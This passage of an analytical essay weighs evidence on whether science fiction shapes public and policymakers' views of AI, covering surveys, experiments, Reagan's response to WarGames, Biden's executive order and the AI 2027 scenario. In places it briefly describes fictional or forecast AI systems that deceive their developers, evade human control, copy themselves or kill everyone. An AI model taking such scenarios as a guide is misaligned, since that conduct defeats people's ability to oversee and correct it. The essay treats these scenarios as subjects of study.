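The same problem affects the 2024 survey. Its researchers pointed out that few people can feel strongly enough about mind uploading to choose films because of it. That is probably true, but general enthusiasm for technology could lead someone both to watch science fiction and to like the idea of mind uploading. The same enthusiasm could explain why people who followed science news were also more supportive of both technologies.

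Brewer and colleagues have better evidence, because they recorded people's viewing habits and then checked whether their views of AI changed. Watching science fiction made no difference on its own, but fans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues became less favourable. News coverage at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a threat (55% of stories against 33%), so the researchers suspect that it encouraged viewers to dwell on the friendlier machines in fiction. Conversations may have had the opposite effect, but the researchers did not record what people said in them.

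Their figures make it possible to work out how large these differences were. They scored each habit from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day), and support for AI from 0 to 4. For each step up in science fiction viewing, the expected change in later support is:

0.02 + (0.06 × news score) − (0.09 × conversation score)

For people who follow technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talk about technology, each step up in science fiction viewing is associated with a score 0.20 points higher on later views of AI, or 0.6 points between the lightest and heaviest viewers. For people who talk about technology nearly every day but hardly ever follow the news, the score is 0.25 points lower per step, or about 0.75 points in total. These are large differences on a scale of 0 to 4, but few people have such lopsided habits. For people who do both nearly every day, the score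 is only 0.07 points lower per step. Including these combinations of habits in the analysis explained less than 1% more of the variation in people's later views. If science fiction does change what people think of AI, it seems to change their views in different directions, and usually only slightly.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, held focus groups and analysed 1,222 responses to a nationwide American survey. They found a statistically significant relationship between people's beliefs about AI in entertainment and about real AI. Those who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a potential emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a surveillance tool.

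This is close to what critics of science fiction fear, namely that films draw attention to the wrong dangers. But someone who already expects robots to destroy humanity will naturally find *The Terminator* realistic. The survey shows that the two beliefs are correlated but can't show which came first.

Differences between generations are also hard to attribute to science fiction. Sartori and Bocca surveyed Italians and found that people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people were. According to Pintér, Sartori and Bocca partly blame dark series and films such as *Black Mirror* and *Ex Machina*. But young people also have most of their careers ahead of them, which is a good reason to worry about AI regardless of what they watch.

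### Reminding people of killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. Young and Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2013 YouGov survey experiment on 1,000 Americans.

Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Separately, half of all respondents said which science fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their opinion of the weapons, while the other half gave their opinion first. The list of titles included several with killer robots, so the first half had such films in mind when they gave their opinion.

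Neither change had a significant effect on opinion overall. In an earlier analysis, Carpenter had also found that the label made no difference, and that people supported a campaign for a ban equally whether or not its name mentioned killer robots. Carpenter concluded that people fear these weapons because the weapons themselves are frightening. The name does seem to affect how the media cover the campaign.

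This is decent evidence against the accusation, because the reminder was assigned at random. But the experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 500 people in each group, the difference in the share opposing the weapons would have a margin of error of around 6 percentage points.

The absence of an effect is also weak evidence about whether the films had already shaped people's opinions, because the experiment tested only whether reminding people of films changes their answers. Respondents who got no reminder had seen many of the same films. If *The Terminator* had turned millions of Americans against armed robots in the 1980s, those people would have opposed the weapons in 2013 whether or not a pollster mentioned the film first.

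The keenest science fiction viewers were the exception. Even without the reminder, they were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and the gap was wider among those who got the reminder. The initial difference is only an association, because people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch. The wider gap is some evidence that thinking about films made fans more hostile to the weapons. But testing several subgroups will sometimes produce an effect by chance, so another team would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

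Young and Carpenter think most people's opposition reflects legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. When they asked respondents to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. People aren't always aware of what has influenced them, so films may still have affected their views. But a politician who dismisses the public's objections as something out of *The Terminator* would be ignoring the reasons people give.

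### Showing people a film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of a film directly by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which journalists investigate a man who says he has built a time machine. Both are near-future science fiction films of about the same length, but only the first features a robot.

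Students who had watched the robot film reported a clearer idea of what care robots could do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not detectably more willing to use such a robot for themselves or a relative. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7 points.

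The researchers emphasise an indirect route from the film to willingness to use a robot. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that the robots suited their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the first step was tested by random assignment. The later steps are associations between students' answers, and students who already liked robots may have reported both a clearer idea and more willingness.

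The experiment measured whether students had a clearer idea of service robots by asking them to rate their own knowledge. They said how far they agreed with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". Nobody asked them to name the chores or checked whether a real robot could do them. The experiment is good evidence that a film can make people feel they understand a technology, but it doesn't show whether they do. If a film about a murderous computer had the same effect, its viewers might feel well informed about losing control of AI after learning mostly wrong things.

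Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and others that tested whether people pick up information from fiction. Participants read stories containing correct and incorrect information, then answered questions about the real world. They used information from fantastical stories, but less than they used information from stories in ordinary settings. Viewers of *The Terminator* probably also discount much, but not all, of what they see.

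*Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and the researchers acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology might have produced more negative reactions. In an earlier experiment by two of the researchers, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. So fiction can make machines seem friendlier, but neither experiment tested frightening fiction.

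Pintér describes a study in which Kumar and Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. The study doesn't show whether the films influenced this view, because it didn't record what the students had thought beforehand, and engineering students who hadn't watched the films might have given the same answers.

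Brewer and colleagues describe a better test, a 2021 experiment by some of the same researchers. People read about AI either as a means of social progress or as a Pandora's box, whose harms nobody can contain once it is open. Alongside the text, some saw pictures of menacing machines from films, such as Skynet and Ultron, while others saw helpful robots. Support for AI was highest among people who got the progress text with helpful robots and lowest among those who got the Pandora's box text with menacing machines.

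This is the best evidence for people who object to Terminator photographs in news coverage, because it shows that an alarming picture and an alarming text can work together. But those two groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the picture contributed. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions, which may not last. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev ran a similar experiment with texts and found hardly any effect on people's opinions of AI, except that a text combining progress with a Pandora's box warning made people feel more positive.

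Fiction can also affect people in ways its critics don't expect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories that were not specifically about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. These results support the claim that stories can change political attitudes, so stories about AI probably do so at least sometimes, but it is risky to guess the direction of the change.

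Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to watch *The Terminator* or a comparable film and then tested their beliefs about AI risk months later. Even if such an experiment found that watching one film had no effect, it wouldn't show that decades of films, jokes and newspaper pictures had none. Science fiction may have distorted public beliefs about AI, but people who say so with confidence are going well beyond the evidence.

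### The imagination gap

Science fiction might affect which futures people can imagine, even if it doesn't change which ones they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for this effect in interviews with 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or worked in IT. Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review of research, under the spelling Pintér.

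The interviewers asked each student to imagine a negative future and a positive future involving AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Separating the questions is useful because someone can describe a robot uprising in detail without expecting one.

The researchers read and annotated every transcript and grouped the answers by theme. They then labelled passages in NVivo, a text-analysis program, to compare different answers by the same student. For instance, they could check whether a student who denied being influenced by science fiction had brought it up anyway. Students also said which future was easier to imagine, and the researchers compared this with how fully and vividly the students described each one.

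Students described bad futures readily, often by referring to a film. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly brief and vague, such as better healthcare or robots that do the washing-up, and few students could think of a film that showed a good future. More than half said the negative future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

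Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Only 15 said they liked it, so at least 35 of the other 45 mentioned it too. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it during the interview. This is good evidence that people pick up these stories from jokes, memes and conversation, and that cinema ticket sales understate how well known the stories are.

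But the students mostly didn't believe the stories. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most of the rest thought films exaggerated something true. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so one-sided that they became more positive about AI. According to Pintér, Hughes and Kitzinger had found something similar in Britain. In their 20 focus groups on subjects such as genetically modified crops and stem cells, people often mentioned science fiction jokingly or critically, as a quick way to express a view they already held.

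Vicsek and Pinter define the gap as a difference in people's ability to imagine good and bad futures, caused by the circulation of dystopian stories. The interviews show the difference, at least among these students, but they can't show that science fiction causes it, because every student had grown up surrounded by the same films and there was nobody to compare them with.

Bad futures may be easier to describe than good ones. One student said that negative futures offer more potential for drama, which is also one reason film-makers prefer dystopias. The difficulty of telling a good story about a happy world could therefore explain both the films and the students' answers, in which case the gap would exist even if nobody had ever made a film about AI.

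The researchers' expectations could also have influenced the results, because they judged how vivid the descriptions were while knowing which future each student was describing. When some students said the positive future was easier to imagine, Vicsek and Pinter suggested that this might be wishful thinking, but they didn't similarly question students who gave the expected answer. They may well be right about the wishful thinking, since they could compare the students' claims with the transcripts, but a stricter study would have used several judges and reported how often they agreed.

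A fairly cheap experiment could test whether a shortage of hopeful fiction makes good AI futures harder to describe than bad ones. Researchers could give half the participants a detailed story about a good future with AI and the other half an unrelated story. A few weeks later, they would ask everyone to describe a good future of their own, and judges who didn't know which story each participant had read would rate the descriptions. If the first group described richer futures that didn't just copy the story, the shortage would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also ask people to imagine good and bad futures for something that has inspired few films, such as fertiliser. If the bad futures were easier to describe by the same margin, science fiction would probably not be the main cause.

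The two rounds of interviews suggest that fiction matters most when people have little experience of AI. Before ChatGPT, many students had used no AI beyond assistants such as Siri, and films were often their main source of ideas about it. The later students drew more on their own use of AI, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. These were different students, and news coverage of AI had also changed, so experience may not explain the whole shift. But Pintér describes a similar finding by Bruckenberger and others, that people who met a real robot adjusted the hopes and fears they had taken from the media.

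Most of the surveys and experiments on fiction and AI predate ChatGPT, so they may overstate how much people rely on films when they think about chatbots or automated hiring today. People may still rely on films when they think about loss of control, because using a chatbot gives them no experience of it.

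## How films and stories have reached presidents and company founders

Surveys of the public can't show how a story affects the few people who can sign a directive or start an AI company. Evidence about them comes from individual cases, which people tend to tell as if the story were the only cause, as when a president watches a film, gets scared and changes policy. To test an account like that, we need to know what officials were already doing and what would probably have happened if the president hadn't seen the film.

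### Reagan's question

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. The military has put this computer in charge of launching nuclear missiles because officers hesitated in a drill. The boy begins what he thinks is a game, which leads the computer to nearly start a real war.

In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct how President Ronald Reagan responded to the film. It opened on 3 June, and Reagan watched it the next evening at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The following Wednesday he met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He put down his notes and described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General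 John Vessey, the most senior US military officer, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a classified order on the security of computers and telecommunications. This sequence of events is more or less the example that defenders of science fiction need.

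*WarGames* reached Camp David through personal connections. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's two screenwriters, says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged the screening by calling Nancy Reagan's office. The Reagans had been regular guests at his parents' dinner parties when he was a child.

The film was also unusually well informed. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, doubted that a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute near Lasker's home. Ware had written a paper in 1967 warning that anyone with the right skills could break into networked computers, and he had helped design NORAD's software. He told the writers that the scenario was plausible because, although the computer was supposed to be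 closed to outsiders, some officers left a connection open to work from home at weekends.

Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had known Ware for years and had heard about the problem from him. The film's warning and Latham's confirmation therefore both came partly from Ware, and a president who counted them as two separate sources would have been too confident. But Latham also had his own evidence. As a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, he knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. He reasoned that other countries could someday do the same to America.

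Reagan's question was easy to check because it was about a fact, and people in his own government had known the answer for years. Seeing the film made him want to hear it.

### What officials were already doing

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft of the directive, survives in the CIA's files with a note that a CIA official wrote on 7 September 1983. The note describes a working group that a member of the National Security Council's staff had set up to rewrite a 1977 directive by President Carter. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The note doesn't mention the question or the film.

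Congress was working on the same problem. *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) is testimony from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, gives a history of the hearings and laws.

| Date | Step | Known link to *WarGames* |
|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Carter signs a directive on protecting telecommunications | None, since it came before the film |
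| July 1978 | The White House budget office issues a circular that covers computer security | None, since it came before the film |
| June 1983 | Reagan questions Vessey | Direct |
| August 1983 | The working group starts to rewrite Carter's directive | None in the CIA's note, though the timing fits |
| 1983 | A House subcommittee holds hearings on computer security | Uncertain |
| October 1983 | GAO tells Congress that the government needs a comprehensive policy | None known |
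| September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 | Through the question to Vessey |
| October 1984 | Congress passes the first federal law on computer crime | Committees watched clips of the film |

Real hackers were also in the news. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young men from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. One of them, aged 17, testified to Congress that September. Reporters compared the group to the film's hero, but the break-ins would have alarmed Congress even without the film.

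Reagan or his successor would therefore very likely have signed some new directive on telecommunications security without the film. It is less certain that the directive would have covered computers. The CIA official wrote that including them "significantly changes" the scope of Carter's policy, and this is the part closest to what Reagan had asked. But the NSA had its own reason to include them, because the distinction between computers and telecommunications was disappearing, a change described in the opening of the final directive. The film probably made the work faster and more urgent, and it may have made the directive broader, though nobody can say by how much.

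Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views on both subjects long before. That may well be right, but Weinberg didn't say the same about computer security, a subject on which Reagan had no long-held views.

Reagan asked about the hacker, but the deeper mistake in the film is letting a machine launch missiles, which NSDD-145 doesn't address. Lasker recalls that the general in charge of NORAD, James Hartinger, liked the film's message about keeping people in the loop. Hartinger told the writers that the Pentagon was always pressing him to take people out of it to save time, and that he slept well because he knew he was in charge. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised on the film, says the government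 put more people in the loop after Reagan saw it, but he gives no evidence. The best-known case of a film changing technology policy is therefore good evidence that a film can make a leader ask about a real danger, but there is hardly any evidence in it that a film can make a leader act on the risk of losing control of machines.

### Undoing the NSA's new powers

Reagan received an accurate answer about the danger, but it didn't settle who should deal with it. Kaplan writes that NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including private ones. The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is narrower. It made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government systems, but officials could only encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies.

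Even the narrower version gave a military intelligence agency a large role in civilian departments. According to CAFE's *The Basement of the White House*, Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, called it "one of the most ill-advised and potentially troublesome directives" any president had issued. GAO officials initially called the directive a positive step and said it was broadly in line with what the House subcommittee had recommended, according to GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). This is further evidence that Congress would have arrived at a similar policy if Reagan had not seen *WarGames*, though probably with a different agency in charge.

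In October 1986, John Poindexter, the national security adviser, used the directive to issue a policy extending protection to "sensitive, but unclassified" information. Critics feared that intelligence agencies would start monitoring who used public databases of news and court cases. His successor withdrew the policy in March 1987. That December, Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for setting standards for civilian systems and left the NSA to give technical advice. Reagan signed it in January 1988.

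(The story has also picked up some errors. MEL Magazine says that privacy concerns stopped the government from ever forming the committee that NSDD-145 called for. In fact Latham testified to Congress as its chairman.)

Senior leaders' alarm had done little to make government computers more secure. In 1985, GAO surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. It then looked at how nine agencies were developing important new systems and found that eight had done no risk analysis. The House committee reported these findings in June 1987, four years after Reagan put his question to Vessey.

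### A plan without a question

In March 1983, three months before he saw *WarGames*, Reagan gave a speech announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Critics soon nicknamed it "Star Wars". New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) traces some of the speech's wording to reports by a council of science-fiction writers and aerospace professionals. The novelist Jerry Pournelle ran the council, and his co-author Larry Niven hosted it at home.

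Reagan consulted few of his own experts before the speech, and one White House technical adviser later said they had been stunned. The government spent billions of dollars on the plan over the following years and had very little to show for it.

New America calls this possibly the biggest influence of science fiction on policy ever. That is probably an exaggeration, because the physicist Edward Teller and some of Reagan's military chiefs had also been urging him to defend the country against missiles. The episode is still useful to compare with the film, since both involved Reagan and stories by writers who had taken technical advice. In June he asked whether the danger in the film was real before acting, whereas in March he had announced a defense against missiles and left scientists to find out whether it could work.

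Some scientists now try to repeat Ware's success on purpose. David Kirby, who studies scientists who advise film-makers, calls this the "WarGames effect". One of his examples is *Contagion* (2011), a pandemic film on which the virologist Ian Lipkin advised. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic, said in 2021 that the film had helped him foresee how fiercely people would compete for vaccines, and that he had insisted on ordering enough for everyone. He added that the film wasn't his main source of advice. A health secretary can ask plenty of epidemiologists about a pandemic film, but a minister who asks experts about an AI film may find that they disagree.

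### Biden and the Entity

President Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer while relaxing at Camp David one weekend, according to the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). The film was *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

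Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Reed's remark appeared in the press the same day. Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) reported in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* that the film had helped inspire the order. The headline goes well beyond what Reed said. They themselves note that the order had been months in the making, that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film, and that nobody had said when he saw it, though it opened on 12 July.

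Reed named other things that had impressed or alarmed Biden, who had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. His science advisers and his cabinet had each devoted two meetings to AI. In June, before the film came out, Biden had met campaigners in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed.

Some of these influences are easy to find in the order. Boak and O'Brien report that the fake images and voices led Biden to give priority to labelling what AI produces, and the order told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling. The film's influence is much harder to find. The closest match is the order's definition of the powerful models whose developers had to share their test results with the government. It included models that could evade human control through deception, which describes the Entity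 quite well. But on 21 July, nine days after the film opened, the White House had published voluntary commitments from AI companies that already listed models copying themselves among the risks to test for. Most officials wouldn't yet have seen the film, so they can hardly have taken that risk from it.

Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order without the film. No published account describes him asking an official whether something like the Entity could exist, or anyone looking into it for him. The film seems to have made a worry he already had somewhat more vivid, and it gave reporters a more interesting story than two cabinet meetings would have.

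A president's private alarm, whatever its source, does not bind the next president. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

### Vance and a forecast told as a story

In April 2025, a small group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future that they meant people to take literally, or nearly so. It describes, month by month, how an invented American company automates its own AI research. The company's researchers find signs that their most advanced system is working against them, while a Chinese rival is close behind, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. The story has two endings, one in which the committee keeps racing and AI kills everyone, and another in which it slows down and people survive, but a very small group ends up with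 most of the power. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it.

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a project Daniel Kokotajlo led after leaving OpenAI. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo and then spoke to Vance for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. Vance said he hadn't listened to the earlier episode but had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that he read *AI 2027*. Nobody has published an account of how he came across it, whether he finished it or whom he discussed it with.

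Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might be enslaved to Chinese AI.

Readers who worry about AI disagree about Vance's answer. Some saw it as a triumph because a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable. Others thought it showed that the story had failed, since he had come away thinking about the race with China. His answer is consistent with either reading. Vance may have taken the dilemma from *AI 2027*, where the committee faces it, but American politicians have said similar things about China and new technology for more than a decade.

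Vance's statements before and after reading it are a better guide. In February 2025, two months before publication, he told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could prevent a new industrial revolution (Fortune, 2025). In the interview with Douthat, he was fairly relaxed about jobs and worried more about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots and about a world without cybersecurity. By September 2026 he was talking about "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He was uncomfortable about a funeral people held for a retired AI model, and thought it "kind of satanic" to ask AI for marital advice. But he continued to argue against excessive regulation.

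His fears had grown stronger, or at least more colourful, but they were still mostly about what chatbots do to people's souls and marriages. There is little sign of the scenario's central fear, that a company loses control of a system it has built. (Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because hacking is one of the first abilities that alarm the government in *AI 2027*.)

A real model had a more visible effect on the administration. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the panic that followed and reports that by May the White House was considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models. Trump set up a weaker, voluntary scheme in June, but even that was a change of direction for a government that had opposed such checks. Having read *AI 2027* may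 have made Vance quicker to see why Mythos mattered, though no reporter seems to have asked him.

### How a forecast differs from a film

Unlike a film-maker, who chooses events that will hold an audience, a forecaster is supposed to ask what is most likely to happen. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, the team based its best guess on trends, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts that had turned out well. One of those forecasts was Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post about what AI would be like in 2026.

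*AI 2027* also came with a separate technical forecast of when AI would reach each stage. Critics have attacked the forecast's growth curves at length, and the team has replied. Critics can't test *The Terminator* this way because it doesn't depend on any figures. The events in *AI 2027* also have dates, so readers can check them one by one and decide how far to trust the rest.

Kokotajlo argues that writing a plan out as a story is a way of testing it, which he called "scenario scrutiny" in an interview with Lawfare. Someone writing a policy paper can propose that America and China agree to slow down and leave it at that, but someone writing a story has to say who inspects the data centres in March and what happens when one side cheats in June, and may discover that the plan doesn't work. In July 2026 his group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which tells the story of such an agreement. He told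 Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

A serious problem with telling a forecast as a story is that detail makes it feel more likely when it should feel less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the previous ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible will easily believe the whole scenario.

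Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The invasion made a better story because it supplied a reason for the break, and the second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

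Kokotajlo's launch post says that his team is "highly uncertain" and hopes the story will "rhyme with reality". A busy politician may well remember the dates but not the uncertainty. Press coverage can also mix forecasts with films. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced Kokotajlo's forecast by asking, among other things, when Skynet would be fully operational.

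### What founders took from novels

Several heads of AI companies have named the fiction that shaped them, most of it hopeful. Elon Musk has often mentioned Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a colony to shorten the dark age that follows. Musk said in 2017 that he had learned from the novels to try to prolong civilisation. His company xAI modelled its chatbot, Grok, on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and took the name from a novel by Robert Heinlein.

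Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all praised Scottish writer Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Culture is a civilisation in which nobody is poor or has to work, and vastly superhuman AIs called Minds run almost everything, kindly and with a sense of humour. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spaceships in the books and has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Hassabis said in 2024 that he had read the novels as a young games programmer and that they were still the best picture of a good future after AGI. Amodei ended *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about what AI could achieve, with a discussion of the Culture novel *The Player of Games*.

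Sam Altman said in 2023 that *Her* was his favourite film about AI and had been prophetic about how people would use it. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, he posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the operating system in the film, then said that she had turned down a request from OpenAI to provide a voice, and that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded eerily like her own. OpenAI withdrew that voice but said it belonged to another actress, hired before the company approached Johansson.

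These statements are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Millions of teenagers read Asimov and Banks and didn't go on to found AI companies, and someone who already loves computers is likely to enjoy novels about them. People also turn their past into a neater story when an interviewer asks what inspired them. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and earned a doctorate in neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind, and he could plausibly have done the same work without reading the Culture novels.

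The founders' fears have a clearer source in a nonfiction book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it in August 2014, when he wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Altman praised it in 2015.

Of the four, Amodei is the most wary of science fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that discussing radical futures in a science-fiction tone makes people take them less seriously, and he tried to avoid that tone. But *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, begins with a scene from *Contact* (1997) in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. The essay also raises the possibility that AI models may learn to rebel partly because their training data contains so many stories about AIs that do.

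### Stross and the Torment Nexus

The novelist Charles Stross, whose book *Accelerando* describes a future in which AI leaves people behind, thinks that technology executives have badly misread science fiction. In a 2023 talk he repeated a joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

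Stross argues that science-fiction writers are entertainers who invent whatever will keep people reading and borrow heavily from earlier writers who did the same. Much of the American tradition goes back to a few magazine editors of the early and middle twentieth century who had strong opinions about who should conquer space. Some readers who absorbed these stories as teenagers are now billionaires, and Stross thinks that some of them are using old novels as plans. His examples include Musk's planned colony on Mars and the metaverse, the virtual world on which Mark Zuckerberg spent more than $10 billion. The word and the idea come from *Snow Crash*, a 1992 novel by Neal Stephenson in which society outside the metaverse has largely collapsed.

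The metaverse is good evidence for his view, because few of Zuckerberg's customers were asking for one. The evidence is weaker for AI, because customers will pay for machines that can do people's work, and companies would want to build them even if nobody had written a novel about them. Naming a ship after a spaceship is a joke that doesn't commit anyone to anything. Even Altman's enthusiasm for *Her* may have affected little more than the sound of a product that OpenAI would have made anyway, since people had been talking to their phones for more than ten years.

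Stross's complaint applies rather well to the Culture. Banks's Minds are kind because he wrote them that way, and the novels are set thousands of years after anyone had to worry about how to make them kind. People in the Culture also have no realistic way to overrule the Minds, so the founders are admiring a loss of control that happens to have gone well. Readers can learn from Banks what a good outcome might feel like, but not how to reach it. Banks was also a socialist who gave his utopia no money and no companies, and his admirers in the industry tend to overlook that too.

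The founder of a technology company is also less likely than a president to have ideas from fiction tested, because a founder can hire people who like the same books and start building. Reagan had to ask a general, who had to ask someone who knew about computers.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis visited Elon Musk's rocket factory in 2012. According to Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair, Musk told him that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk says that Musk sat in silence for almost a minute. Musk later invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on its work.

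## Whether stories of catastrophe crowd out or discredit other concerns

Critics say that talk of AI destroying humanity, whether from a film or the head of an AI company, does harm in two ways. It may crowd out concern about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fraud. It may also discredit serious warnings, because people find it easy to laugh at a danger that sounds like the plot of a film. The two effects are unlikely to occur in the same people, because the first requires them to take the catastrophe seriously and the second requires them to dismiss it.

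### The charge of distraction

Governments have often heard that stories of catastrophe crowd out other concerns. In November 2023, as Britain's summit at Bletchley Park opened, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked in a London speech whether it wasn't existential for older people to lose their health care because of a faulty algorithm. A House of Lords committee later concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said it couldn't rule out catastrophe.

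*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Critics say, for instance, that such talk brings more hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. The paper responds that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and that even if the talk did attract money, it wouldn't follow that anyone stopped worrying about bias. It does accept that executives could cause a distraction by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

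*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial against talk of doomsday, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but the discussion could still crowd out or discredit other concerns.

### Five headlines about extinction

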